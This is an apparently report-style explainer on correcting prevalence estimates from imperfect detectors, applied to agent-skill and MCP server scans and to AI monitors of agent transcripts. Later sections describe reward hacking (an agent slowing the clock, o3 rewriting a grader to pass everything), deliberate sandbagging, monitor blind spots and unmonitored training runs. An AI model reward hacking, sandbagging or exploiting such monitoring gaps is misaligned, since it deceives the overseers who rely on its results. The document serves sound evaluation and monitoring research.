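| Rogan-Gladen | 0.93% | ±1.84 |
| PPI | 0.95% | ±1.39 |
| PPI++ | 0.99% | ±0.58 |
| Labels alone | 1.00% | ±0.62 |

Both Rogan-Gladen and ordinary PPI give worse estimates than ignoring the detector, because the 50 false alarms in the sample add more noise than the 8 correct flags remove. Even PPI++ improves only slightly on the labels alone. If people label a simple random sample, a detector with 95% specificity therefore adds very little to an estimate of a problem with 1% prevalence.

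Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also compared the methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used two LLM judges to predict the human choices for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 choices per pair. Each method was given the human choices for only 10% of the comparisons. Across 1,000 random splits, the average width of the 90% interval for a win rate ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, from 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI, and from 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the Rogan-Gladen intervals covered most of the possible range.

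These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. A standard 90% interval based on 41 to 49 human choices alone is at most about 0.26 wide, so even with PPI++ the judges' verdicts on the other comparisons seem to have added little. PPI++ was useful here mostly because it did not make the estimates worse. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the best weight for PPI++ to give a judge's verdicts approaches zero as J does, so the estimate approaches the share found in the human labels alone, while Rogan-Gladen becomes increasingly erratic.

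Rogan-Gladen's advantage is that the labelled sample can have a different prevalence from the population. The benchmark in the first section had 1,000 items, 100 of them harmful, and the detector flagged 125. If an analyst used it to correct the registry's 5.75% flag rate, PPI would subtract the benchmark's 2.5-point overstatement and give 3.25%, more than three times the true figure. Rogan-Gladen would give the true figure of 1%, because it uses only the sensitivity and specificity from the benchmark. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when prevalence shifts, provided the error rates are known and the judge's errors depend only on the true label.

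The choice therefore depends mainly on where the labels came from. PPI++ is the better method if they came from a random sample of the registry. If the only labels are from a benchmark built from other sources, Rogan-Gladen is usable, but it assumes the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on the benchmark as on the registry.

### Correcting with precision alone

A simpler correction multiplies the flag rate by precision. In the example, precision is 800 / 5,750, or 13.9%, and 5.75% × 13.9% is 0.8%. This is the share of all items that are both harmful and flagged. It is lower than the true 1% because it excludes the 200 harmful items that the detector missed. Dividing by sensitivity would account for them, but reviewers can't measure sensitivity by checking only flagged items.

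The correction requires reviewing only a sample of flagged items and gives a lower bound on prevalence. The bound holds only if the sample is drawn at random from the same flags, the reviewers judge the items correctly and the team allows for sampling error. Precision from a benchmark can't be used instead, because precision depends on how common harmful items are. The example detector had a precision of 64% when 10% of items were harmful. Multiplying the 5.75% flag rate by 64% gives 3.7%, which is far above the true prevalence.

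### A corrected rate for agent skills

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the Rogan-Gladen estimator to a scan of 31,132 skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. Their scanner searched for suspicious patterns with fixed rules and language-model filters, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check the candidates. It flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%, as having at least one vulnerability.

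To measure the scanner's errors, two security researchers labelled 200 skills from this collection without seeing the scanner's results. The team had not used these skills to develop the scanner. It caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable skills, a sensitivity of 82.5%, and passed 129 of the 137 benign ones, a specificity of 94.2%. The corrected prevalence is (0.261 + 0.942 − 1) / (0.825 + 0.942 − 1), or 26.5%.

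The two figures are close because false alarms and missed cases almost cancel out at this prevalence. But in a registry where 5% of skills were vulnerable, the same error rates would produce a flag rate of 9.7%, nearly double the true share. Multiplying the observed flag rate of 26.1% by the scanner's precision of 86.7% gives only 22.6%, because this simpler correction removes false alarms without adding back the vulnerable skills the scanner missed.

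The 95% interval in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 23.1% to 30.2%, appears too narrow. Applying the variance formula the paper describes to its validation counts gives about 21.5% to 31.4%. Neither interval accounts for mistakes in the human labels.

The correction also covers only the broad condition that the researchers labelled, which includes careless practices such as not specifying exact versions of the software a skill depends on. The paper describes 5.2% of skills as having high-severity patterns that suggest malicious intent, but the validation didn't measure error rates for that category separately. The overall error rates imply that about 4.3% of all skills were false alarms, but it is unknown how many of those were in the high-severity category. When the researchers manually reviewed the 87 skills they considered riskiest, they found clear signs of malicious intent in 23.

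### Policy violations that are rarer than the detector's mistakes

False alarms matter most when the problem is very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Each day the system samples content, and a language model labels it against a written policy.

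Pinterest keeps its rates confidential, but the paper gives an example in which 0.1% of views go to violating content. Suppose the model finds 90% of violations and wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless content, a specificity of 99.9%. Out of a million views, it would correctly label 900 of the 1,000 violating ones and wrongly label 999 of the harmless ones. The measured prevalence would be 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Missing more violations would have a much smaller effect. If the model found only half of them, the measured prevalence would be 0.15%.

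Correcting for such a small false-positive rate requires many labelled harmless items. If people checked 3,000 and found no false positives, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within half its value would take about 15,000 items. Dobi and colleagues therefore normally report the uncorrected figure and monitor the error rates. As a rule of thumb, they apply the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change they want to detect.

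Pinterest also uses another imperfect detector, the safety models that give each item a risk score, to help choose which items to label. The system samples high-scoring and widely viewed items more often, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, as Xiong and Zhang did with their groups of skills. In three policy areas, the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation with 10,000 labels a day, they narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Mistakes in the risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the scores never serve as labels.

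### When the detector reports nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate meant to catch faulty conversations failed none in a batch of 100, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch, such as problems with cart contents or order confirmation.

When the flag rate is zero, the numerator of the Rogan-Gladen formula is specificity − 1, which can't be above zero, so the corrected estimate is zero or negative however many defects there are. If the gate never flags anything, its J is also zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

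Zero flags would be informative if the detector were known to catch the problem. For instance, if a detector independently caught 20% of faulty conversations, zero flags in 100 conversations would suggest that no more than about 15% were faulty. Here the gate had caught none of the 23 known defects, so there was no evidence that its sensitivity was above zero, and its clean result put no upper limit on the number of faulty conversations.

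Zhang and colleagues traced the lack of alerts to the system's design. The LLM judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations from a larger set, a flag rate of 57%. But the gate ignored the judge's notes and scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator could correct the 57% rate after measuring how often the notes were right.

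The paper also considers a gate that reports defects in 10% of cases. With a sensitivity of 20% and perfect specificity, the true prevalence would be 50%. With a specificity of 95% it would be 33%, and with 90% it would be zero, since false alarms alone could account for every flag. Nobody had measured the gate's specificity, and the 20% sensitivity was a rough figure for recurring types of defect, not for individual conversations. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their estimate of a three- to sixfold undercount as an illustration.

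### Error rates borrowed from another population

These corrections assume that error rates measured on one population hold on another, and this is the assumption that fails most often. In an extreme example, Cisco's skill scanner, discussed in the previous section, flagged 76% of the skills in *The Devil Wears Markdown*. Correcting that figure with the scanner's error rates from *AgentTrap* gives a prevalence of about 350%. An analyst would notice that this is impossible, but a smaller mismatch between the populations would produce a wrong answer that looked reasonable.

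Error rates can vary just as much within one registry. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports that the scanner flagged 60 of 89 security-testing skills, and manual review found about 68% of those flags to be consistent with legitimate tools. That implies a false-positive rate of at least 58% for security skills, ten times the 5.8% in the overall validation. The paper multiplies the 67.4% flag rate by the share of flags that held up to estimate a true vulnerability rate of 21.4%. This estimate is better read as a lower bound, because it removes false positives but doesn't add the vulnerable skills the scanner missed.

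Correcting scores with borrowed error rates can rank two models in the wrong order, and by a wider margin than the raw scores do. Fiedler compared two language models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One LLM judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the resulting gap in scores. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its true lead.

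Measuring error rates separately for each group avoids assuming that they are equal, but leaves fewer labels per group. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented cities, films and scientists under six kinds of prompt, and used an automatic scorer to identify unsupported claims. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916 against labels from another language model. Its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts, although each prompt had only 48 labelled responses and the differences could have been due to chance. Using the scorer's labels, the difference between two of the prompts was 11.3 points, compared with 7.0 using the reference labels. Correcting each prompt's result with its own error rates gave a difference of 3.2 points, but the interval, from −14.6 to 19.7, was too wide to be useful.

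The most direct remedy is to take the labelled sample from the population that the estimate describes. Dobi and colleagues send a random subset of each day's sample to human reviewers and weight their labels in the same way as the model's. If the model makes more mistakes on widely viewed content, an unweighted sample would understate the errors in a measure based on views. Similarly, a registry operator who wants to know how many installations, rather than listings, involve harmful skills would need to weight the labelled skills by how often people install them.

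## What a scanner does not reach

The corrections in the previous section estimate how common a problem is among the items a detector examined. A registry, a company network or a developer's logs may also contain items the detector never examined, and problems it wasn't designed to find. Readers who see a rate for "MCP servers" will probably assume it covers these too.

### Four kinds of missing coverage

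Coverage can be missing in four ways, which bias a reported rate differently.

| What is missing | Example | Effect on the reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Systems absent from the inventory | A private MCP server that no public registry lists | Too high or too low for the wider population, depending on how unlisted systems differ |
| Content that the scanner could not fetch or read | A server whose code repository no longer exists | Too low if the operator counts the server as clean; too high or too low if the operator leaves it out |
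| Kinds of harm outside the catalogue | Data theft, if the scanner has no rule for it | Too low for harm in general; unaffected for the kinds in the catalogue |
| Kinds inside the catalogue that the method recognises poorly | Code that may or may not pass a stranger's text to a command line | Missed cases make it too low; false alarms make it too high |

Suppose a registry lists 1,000 servers, 100 of them harmful, and a scanner can read only 700, including 50 of the harmful ones. The true rate of harmful servers is 10%. Even a perfect scanner would report 7.1% if its operator left out the unread servers, and 5% if the operator counted them as clean. Now suppose the scanner has no rule for the harm done by 20 of the 50 harmful servers it can read, catches 20 of the other 30, and raises 15 false alarms. It flags 35 servers, or 5% of those it read.

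The Rogan-Gladen correction deals only with the last row of the table. With error rates measured against the scanner's own catalogue, it would give 30 out of 700, or 4.3%, which is further from 10% than the raw figure. The correction removes the false alarms and restores the 10 missed cases, but it can't add the 20 servers that do some other kind of harm or the 50 the scanner couldn't read.

### Systems absent from the inventory

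Nobody has a complete list of MCP servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes four searches in July 2026 that drew on eleven public sources, including package registries, code-hosting sites and internet-wide scans, and confirmed about 640 active servers. In May, Censys, a company that scans the internet, had counted more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints. An endpoint may not be an active server, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the searches missed most of the servers.

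Organisations also run servers that outsiders can't find. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) used two public directories and left out private, corporate and invite-only registries, which have no public interface to search. Of the 179 listed endpoints the study tried, only 76 accepted a connection within five seconds. The other 103 may be dead, slow or closed to outsiders, and a failed connection doesn't show which.

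The same problem exists inside a single company. Canale and Soulis point out that software inventories list installed products, while an AI agent can be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer. Their Agent Detector therefore looks for connections to AI services, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 service entries. It misses agents that reach their model through a relay with an unfamiliar address and agents that run in the Linux environment inside Windows.

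The detector misses some other agents because of when it scans. In about one scan in three, it detected an agent that runs intermittently. If hourly scans detect such an agent independently, eight scans would find it at least once 96% of the time. More scans won't find the agent behind the unfamiliar relay, because every scan uses the same catalogue.

### What the MCP registry census could read

The fullest account of unread content is *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), a census of the public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry stores descriptions and links but not the servers' code, so Kraishan had to fetch the code from GitHub and did not obtain it for about a third of the servers.

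| Servers | Number |
|---|---|
| Listed in the registry | 21,643 |
| No usable link to a GitHub repository | 4,453 |
| Repository no longer available | 2,548 |
| No files within the reading limits | 263 |
| File listing unavailable | 24 |
| Repository blocked or forbidden | 2 |
| Scanned | 14,353 (66.3%) |

The census could count a repository as scanned after reading only part of it. It fetched at most 40 files from each repository and at most 200 KB of each file, giving priority to the files that start the server or handle its tools. It fetched only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code, common configuration formats, and files that list dependencies or describe deployment. It also skipped 10,004 test, demonstration and sample files. A server written in Go or Rust could therefore count as scanned because its repository contained a configuration file, even though the scanner read none of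 its program code.

Kraishan accepts that the limits can hide problems in very large repositories. The census data support this. Among servers of similar age and popularity, those with 2.7 times as many fetched files had 1.9 times the odds of a high-severity finding. Some of the extra findings would be false alarms, but reading more files would probably also reveal more real problems.

A scanner that runs the code instead of reading it misses a different set of servers. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) began with 21,097 listings from nine registries, and the researchers tried to start servers from 7,222 of them (34.2%). They succeeded with 86.3% of the Python servers but only 23.5% of those written in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust. Servers using Python or Node, a system for running JavaScript, made up 97% of the resulting collection. The researchers therefore limit their prevalence estimates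 to open-source servers that run locally.

### Why unread servers count as unknown

The census scanner flagged 1,599 servers, or 11.14% of those it scanned, for at least one high-severity problem. Kraishan excluded unscanned servers from this rate. Counting them as clean without checking their code would have lowered it to 7.4%.

The mistake also matters for individual servers. A user who sees "no problems found" next to a server will assume that something inspected it, and so may give it access to files or passwords. If the server's repository has disappeared, the listing should show that nobody could check it.

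Leaving unread servers out of the percentage avoids this false reassurance, but readers still can't tell how many were left out. An operator can report the flagged, unflagged and unknown servers separately. In the census, 7.4% of registered servers had a high-severity flag, 58.9% were scanned without one, and 33.7% were unknown. If the scanner read only 40 of a server's 400 files, that server belongs somewhere between the last two groups, and a careful report would give the share of files read.

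### Precision in eight threat classes

The census scanner used 31 text patterns to look for eight classes of problem. The table gives the share of findings in a labelled sample that were real, and the share of scanned servers flagged before and after correction.

| Class and severity | What it covers | Precision | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure (high) | Settings that open the server to any caller | 71% | 9.57% | 6.83% |
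| Unpinned dependency (low) | Required software without a fixed version | 93% | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| Unvalidated outbound fetch (medium) | Fetching a web address without checking it | 71% | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Command injection (high) | Running outside text as a command | 17% | 1.06% | 0.18% |
| Ambient authority (medium) | Broader permissions than the task needs | 24% | 0.88% | 0.21% |
| Insecure secrets (medium) | Careless handling of passwords or keys | 38% | 0.69% | 0.26% |
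| Token passthrough (high) | Forwarding a caller's credential to another service | 79% | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning (high) | Instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description | none measured | 0% | none |

To measure precision, Kraishan labelled 42 findings from each of the seven classes that had any, 294 in total, with at most one from any server. Kraishan also labelled 120 files without findings, bringing the total to 414 labels. The findings came in mixed order so that the labeller's standards would not shift between classes. Any case the written rules could not settle counted as a false alarm.

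Of the 294 findings, 165 (56%) were real. This average gives every class the same weight, although exposure accounts for more than half of the flagged cases. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged raises precision to about 68%. The per-class figures are rough because each rests on only 42 labels. The 95% interval runs from 8% to 31% for command injection and from 81% to 98% for unpinned dependencies.

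The order of the classes makes sense given how text patterns work. A pattern can identify a dependency without a fixed version from a single line. It can also find code that runs a command, but the risk of command injection depends on where the command's text came from, which may be several functions away. The patterns include exceptions for comments, sample credentials and the like, but they can't follow a value through a program. Kraishan therefore suggests letting flags in the precise classes block a software release automatically, and sending flags for command injection or ambient authority through data-flow analysis before a person reviews them.

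A correct label can also mean less than its class name suggests. *Securing the AI Agent* argues that source code can't, in general, prove that a server is open to unauthenticated callers. For example, a program that accepts connections from anywhere may sit behind a company firewall. Kraishan did not run or contact the servers, so 6.83% estimates the share of servers that contain risky settings, not the share that a stranger could use.

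### Harms the catalogue leaves out

None of the eight classes covers a server that quietly sends its users' messages to its author. Kraishan cites earlier work that lists sixteen threats over the life of an MCP server, including fake installers. The census reports at least one problem in 15.2% of scanned servers, but that figure covers only the eight classes and is not corrected for false alarms.

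As with skills, published vulnerability rates for MCP servers may differ as much because of the detectors as because of the servers. Kraishan mentions one study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of 1,899 servers and another that found 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 entries, or 1.2%.

A scanner that uses a fixed catalogue of code patterns cannot detect some kinds of harm because they depend on behaviour. According to *Securing the AI Agent*, if an agent reveals its passwords when asked in the right way, that weakness generally shows up only in conversation. Adding more patterns would not help much, but testing the agent in conversation might.

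### Zero detections of tool poisoning

The catalogue includes tool poisoning, but Kraishan reports that the scanner detected it in none of 14,353 servers, with an upper limit of 0.027%. Kraishan also notes that the scanner's patterns can't detect disguised instructions.

That limit is too low even for undisguised tool poisoning. The scanner searched for it only in tool descriptions, which it managed to extract from just 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Zero detections in 4,238 repositories gives an upper limit of about 0.09% if the patterns catch every case, or about 0.18% if they catch half. The patterns' sensitivity is unknown because there were no real cases to test them on.

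### From 11.14% to about 7.6%

Kraishan corrected each class by multiplying its observed rate by its precision. The corrected rates for exposure, token passthrough and command injection add up to about 7.6% of scanned servers with a high-severity problem, down from 11.14%. This sum counts servers with problems in two classes twice, but there were few of them. The total is still approximate, because the interval for exposure alone runs from 5.4% to 7.9%.

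Correcting prevalence by precision alone is likely to give too low a figure here, for two reasons. It leaves out missed cases, as the previous section explained. It also applies the precision of single findings to a count of servers, although the scanner made about two findings for each class it flagged on a server. A server with two doubtful findings has a problem if either is real, and that is more likely than one particular finding being real.

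### What 120 unflagged files can show

Kraishan found 2 real problems, both token passthrough, in the 120 files the scanner had not flagged. That is a miss rate of 1.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.5% to 5.9%. The census treats this rate as a limit on how much its corrected figures understate the true ones. It also reports recall of 94% to 100% for each class within the labelled sample.

These figures look reassuring mainly because they don't account for how many files each sampled file represents. The scanner read 248,817 files and found nothing in about 244,000 of them, so if the 120 were a random sample of those, each represents about 2,000 files. The 2 missed problems then imply about 4,100 files with missed problems, with an interval of about 1,100 to 14,300. The scanner flagged token passthrough on only 98 servers, so it probably missed far more cases than it caught.

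The 1.7% miss rate is also per file, so the share of servers that the scanner wrongly passed could be higher. The scan covered about 17 files per server. If missed problems were scattered among files at random, about a quarter of all servers would have at least one. The true share is probably lower than that, because a careless developer is likely to repeat the same mistake in several files.

For the other classes, finding no misses in 120 files is weak evidence. For example, as many as 3% of unflagged files, or more than 7,000, could still contain a command injection.

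All of this depends on one person's judgement. If that person had decided one of the two cases differently, the estimated number of missed files would have halved. Without a second labeller, nobody knows how often such decisions were close.

The 120 files also provide no information about the 7,290 servers that the scanner didn't reach. If none of them has a high-severity problem, the corrected rate for the whole registry is about 5%, and if all of them do, it is about 39%. Neither extreme is likely, but the unscanned servers could differ from the rest. The scanner gave a high-severity flag to 44.2% of the scanned servers that used an outdated connection method, 12.3% of those that used its replacement, and 9.3% of those with no remote connection. Kraishan thinks the outdated method is a sign of older and less maintained code, and servers whose repositories have vanished may well have such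 code too. Getting the code for even a small random sample of the unscanned servers from their developers would narrow the range considerably.

### Estimating what every detector missed

When two detectors have examined the same items, we can sometimes use the overlap between their results to estimate how many problems both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. To count the fish in a lake, for example, they catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

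For two detectors, A and B, the formula is

total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both.

Suppose detector A finds 50 harmful servers, detector B finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. The detectors found 70 different servers between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

The formula assumes that both detectors examined the same set of items, that the set didn't change in between, and that people can tell when two findings concern the same problem. It also has to be applied to confirmed problems, not raw flags. If two scanners each flag 100 of 1,000 harmless skills at random, about 10 will be on both lists, and the formula will give an estimate of 1,000 harmful skills, which is the whole registry. The ClawHub scanners agree little more often than chance, so their unverified flags would give a similarly inflated estimate.

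Most importantly, A's success on an item must not make B's success more or less likely. Detectors that share a blind spot break this assumption. Suppose that of 100 harmful servers, 50 keep their harmful code in files that neither detector opens. Among the other 50, A finds 40, B finds 25, and 20 are on both lists. The estimate is 40 × 25 / 20 = 50, which suggests that only 5 servers remain undiscovered, when the actual number is 55. The counts don't reveal the error, because they would be the same if the hidden 50 didn't exist.

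*Exposed by Design* confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers in four searches, or 640 different servers in total. A four-search version of the formula would put the total number of active servers at about 800, assuming each search was an independent random draw from all of them. That is far below the more than 21,000 endpoints Censys had estimated. The searches used largely the same sources, so none of them could find a server that was missing from all of those sources.

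Detectors can also be too different. If A reads only code and B reads only written instructions, they will rarely find the same harmful skill even when both work well, and the formula will overestimate the total. If they have no finds in common, it divides by zero. Capture-recapture works best when the detectors use separate methods but each could find any of the problems. A scanner and a human reviewer who chooses files at random come closer to meeting both conditions than two scanners built on similar language models.

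### Unmonitored activity inside AI companies

Shared blind spots also affect how AI companies check their own monitors. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. Under the capture-recapture formula, that result would mean the monitor misses nothing. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* argues that the result reveals little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, which would also be the easiest for a monitor to catch.

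A monitor also can't flag activity that never reaches it. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's monitor had not covered reinforcement learning training runs when METR's review began (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). By November, OpenAI said that its monitors track all activity by its frontier research models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*). GovAI recommends that companies publish, for each type of deployment, the fraction of model outputs they monitor, because a high overall fraction can hide a type of use that nobody monitors.

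## Monitoring agent transcripts when misbehaviour is rare

If one transcript in a thousand contains misbehaviour, even a fairly accurate monitor that reads every transcript can raise dozens of false alarms for each correct flag, because nearly all of the transcripts show ordinary work. Testers also have difficulty measuring what the monitor misses, since they need real cases of misbehaviour and have very few.

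### From transcript to flag

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which part of the transcript it reads, how often it gives a score and how it calculates that score. The paper's monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, averaging several answers from the same model. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags the transcript the first time the score reaches it.

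Long transcripts may have to go to the monitor in pieces. METR (2025) split them into chunks and repeated the first five messages in each chunk so the monitor would know the task. The monitor returned a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. If an operator flags a transcript whenever any of its chunks reaches the threshold, longer transcripts will produce more false alarms. For example, a 0.5% chance of a false alarm per chunk becomes 9.5% over 20 chunks if the chunks are independent. Error rates measured on chunks or short transcripts therefore don't apply to long transcripts.

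The threshold usually depends on how many flags people have time to read. METR reports results at a 5% false-positive rate because that was roughly what its staff could handle during an evaluation. But its monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. When most scores are at the extremes, moving the threshold from 4 to 7 changes very little, so the operator has little control over the number of flags.

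A threshold chosen for one monitoring model may also be wrong for another. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes a comparison in which Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge transcripts more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus. An operator who replaces the monitoring model but keeps the threshold could get many more or far fewer flags even if the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

When activity is flagged, a person examines it, judges whether it is concerning and decides what to do. Much of this is offline monitoring, meaning the review happens after the agent has acted. It can limit further damage and provide evidence, but it can't prevent the flagged action.

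### One bad transcript in a thousand

Suppose agents produce one million transcripts and 1,000 of them contain misbehaviour. A monitor with 80% sensitivity catches 800 and misses 200. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless transcripts. Only about one in 63 of its 50,750 flags is correct. At ten minutes per flag, people would need about 8,500 hours to review them all.

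For half of the flags to be real, there must be as many false alarms as correct flags:

false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) = sensitivity × prevalence.

The required false-positive rate is therefore 0.80 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.08%. That is roughly one-sixtieth of 5%.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
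| 0.1% | 800 | 999 | 44% |
| about 0.08% | 800 | 800 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 800 | 100 | 89% |

The table is optimistic because it keeps sensitivity at 80% throughout. Raising the threshold to lower the false-positive rate usually makes the monitor catch fewer real cases.

To show that a monitor's false-positive rate is no higher than 0.08%, testers would need about 3,750 labelled harmless transcripts without a single flag.

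F1 scores hide this problem when a test set contains many bad transcripts. The monitor in the example has an F1 of 0.86 if half of the transcripts are bad, but 0.03 if one in a thousand is. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report sensitivity at a false-positive rate below 10% instead of F1, though that limit would still allow up to 99,900 false alarms in the example.

Operators can add a second monitor that rereads only the flagged transcripts. If it keeps 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false alarms, 720 real cases and 999 false ones remain. Precision rises from 1.6% to 42%, while overall sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%. Testers have to measure the 90% and 2% rates on transcripts that the first monitor flagged. The second monitor's false-positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary transcripts, because it is more likely to flag a harmless transcript that the first monitor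 also flagged.

### METR's labelled transcripts

METR had begun using monitors in its evaluations of AI models but had no labelled transcripts to test them on. It therefore built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset of 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models attempt 403 software and research tasks.

MALT mainly covers two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or ignoring its rules instead of doing the work. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example by making a mistake.

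| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Unprompted reward hacking | 103 |
| Unprompted giving up despite ample resources | 32 |
| Unprompted reasoning about the nature of the task | 15 |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as hardcoding answers | 34 |
| Prompted behaviour, mostly resembling sandbagging | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not checked | 8,229 |

Some transcripts have several labels, so the rows add up to slightly more than the total. METR expects about 6% of the presumed benign transcripts, or nearly 500, to be mislabelled. If a monitor correctly flagged those, the flags would appear to be false alarms. METR therefore tested its monitors only on transcripts that people had reviewed.

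The 103 cases of reward hacking in MALT came from searches for unusual scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from automated classification. People then confirmed each one. Reward hacking that leaves none of these signs is probably missing from the dataset, so a monitor's sensitivity may be higher on MALT than on all reward hacking.

METR also looked for natural sandbagging, but found no examples of most kinds and none of the most severe. It therefore instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. References to these instructions often appeared in the model's reasoning, which would have made the sandbagging too easy to detect, so METR used another model to remove them. METR put the harmless transcripts through the same editing process so that monitors couldn't use signs of editing to detect sandbagging.

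At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The best AUROC was 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, and when only one transcript in a thousand is bad, an operator can use only the few thresholds with very low false-positive rates. METR says there is "still significant room for improvement" at those thresholds.

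The sensitivities are also rough estimates. With 103 positive cases, a measured sensitivity of 87% is compatible with a true value from about 80% to 92%. METR did little to improve its prompts and used the same ones for every model, so better prompts might improve the results.

Some of the missed cases were surprisingly simple. In one transcript, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster changed the clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not manipulated any timers. Lowering the threshold would not have caught this case, because obviously harmless transcripts also score 0.

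Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to how well it detected reward hacking, but made it worse at detecting sandbagging. METR suspects that reward hacking usually appears in the agent's code, while an agent can sandbag without leaving any evidence in its output. A deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake by a weaker model. METR therefore advises against relying on monitors of individual transcripts to catch sandbagging, even when they can read the reasoning. Comparing an agent's results across many tasks might reveal a pattern that no single transcript shows.

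### Newer models on the same transcripts

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

All the monitors recognised the misbehaviour in a case where OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. The agent found that it shared a software library with the program grading it, and changed the grading function so that every answer would pass. It explained in its reasoning that this would produce a perfect score.

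Sensitivity to reward hacking rose considerably over the year, while sensitivity to sandbagging hardly changed from METR's 78%. This fits METR's explanation that some sandbagging leaves little for any monitor to find, however capable. The gain on reward hacking may be partly misleading, because METR published much of MALT in October 2025 and newer models may have seen those transcripts in training. METR withheld the transcripts for tasks that were not already public, and could use them to check whether the gain is real.

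Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's prompt to keep the results comparable. When a model refuses to label a transcript in everyday monitoring, operators need to count it as unreviewed, not clean, and send it to another model or a person.

Hall and Thompson also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents in ordinary use. MALT's tasks come from tests of AI ability, and most of its bad transcripts come from a model instructed to misbehave. Data from ordinary use can test whether monitors also recognise risky behaviour that arises during normal work.

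### Estimating a rate without finding every case

Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. An estimate of the total can allow for cases the monitors miss without identifying them.

Suppose 10% of the million transcripts are bad. The same monitor catches 80,000 of them, misses 20,000 and raises 45,000 false alarms, so it flags 12.5% of all transcripts. An analyst who knows the error rates can apply the prevalence correction described earlier and recover the true 10%. But the correction doesn't identify the 20,000 bad transcripts that the monitor missed, so an operator who needed to stop every bad agent would still have to look for them.

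When misbehaviour is rare, even its rate is hard to estimate, because a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can exceed the true prevalence, as the earlier examples of the correction showed. Hall and Thompson's favourable conclusion about estimating rates therefore applies best to fairly common behaviour.

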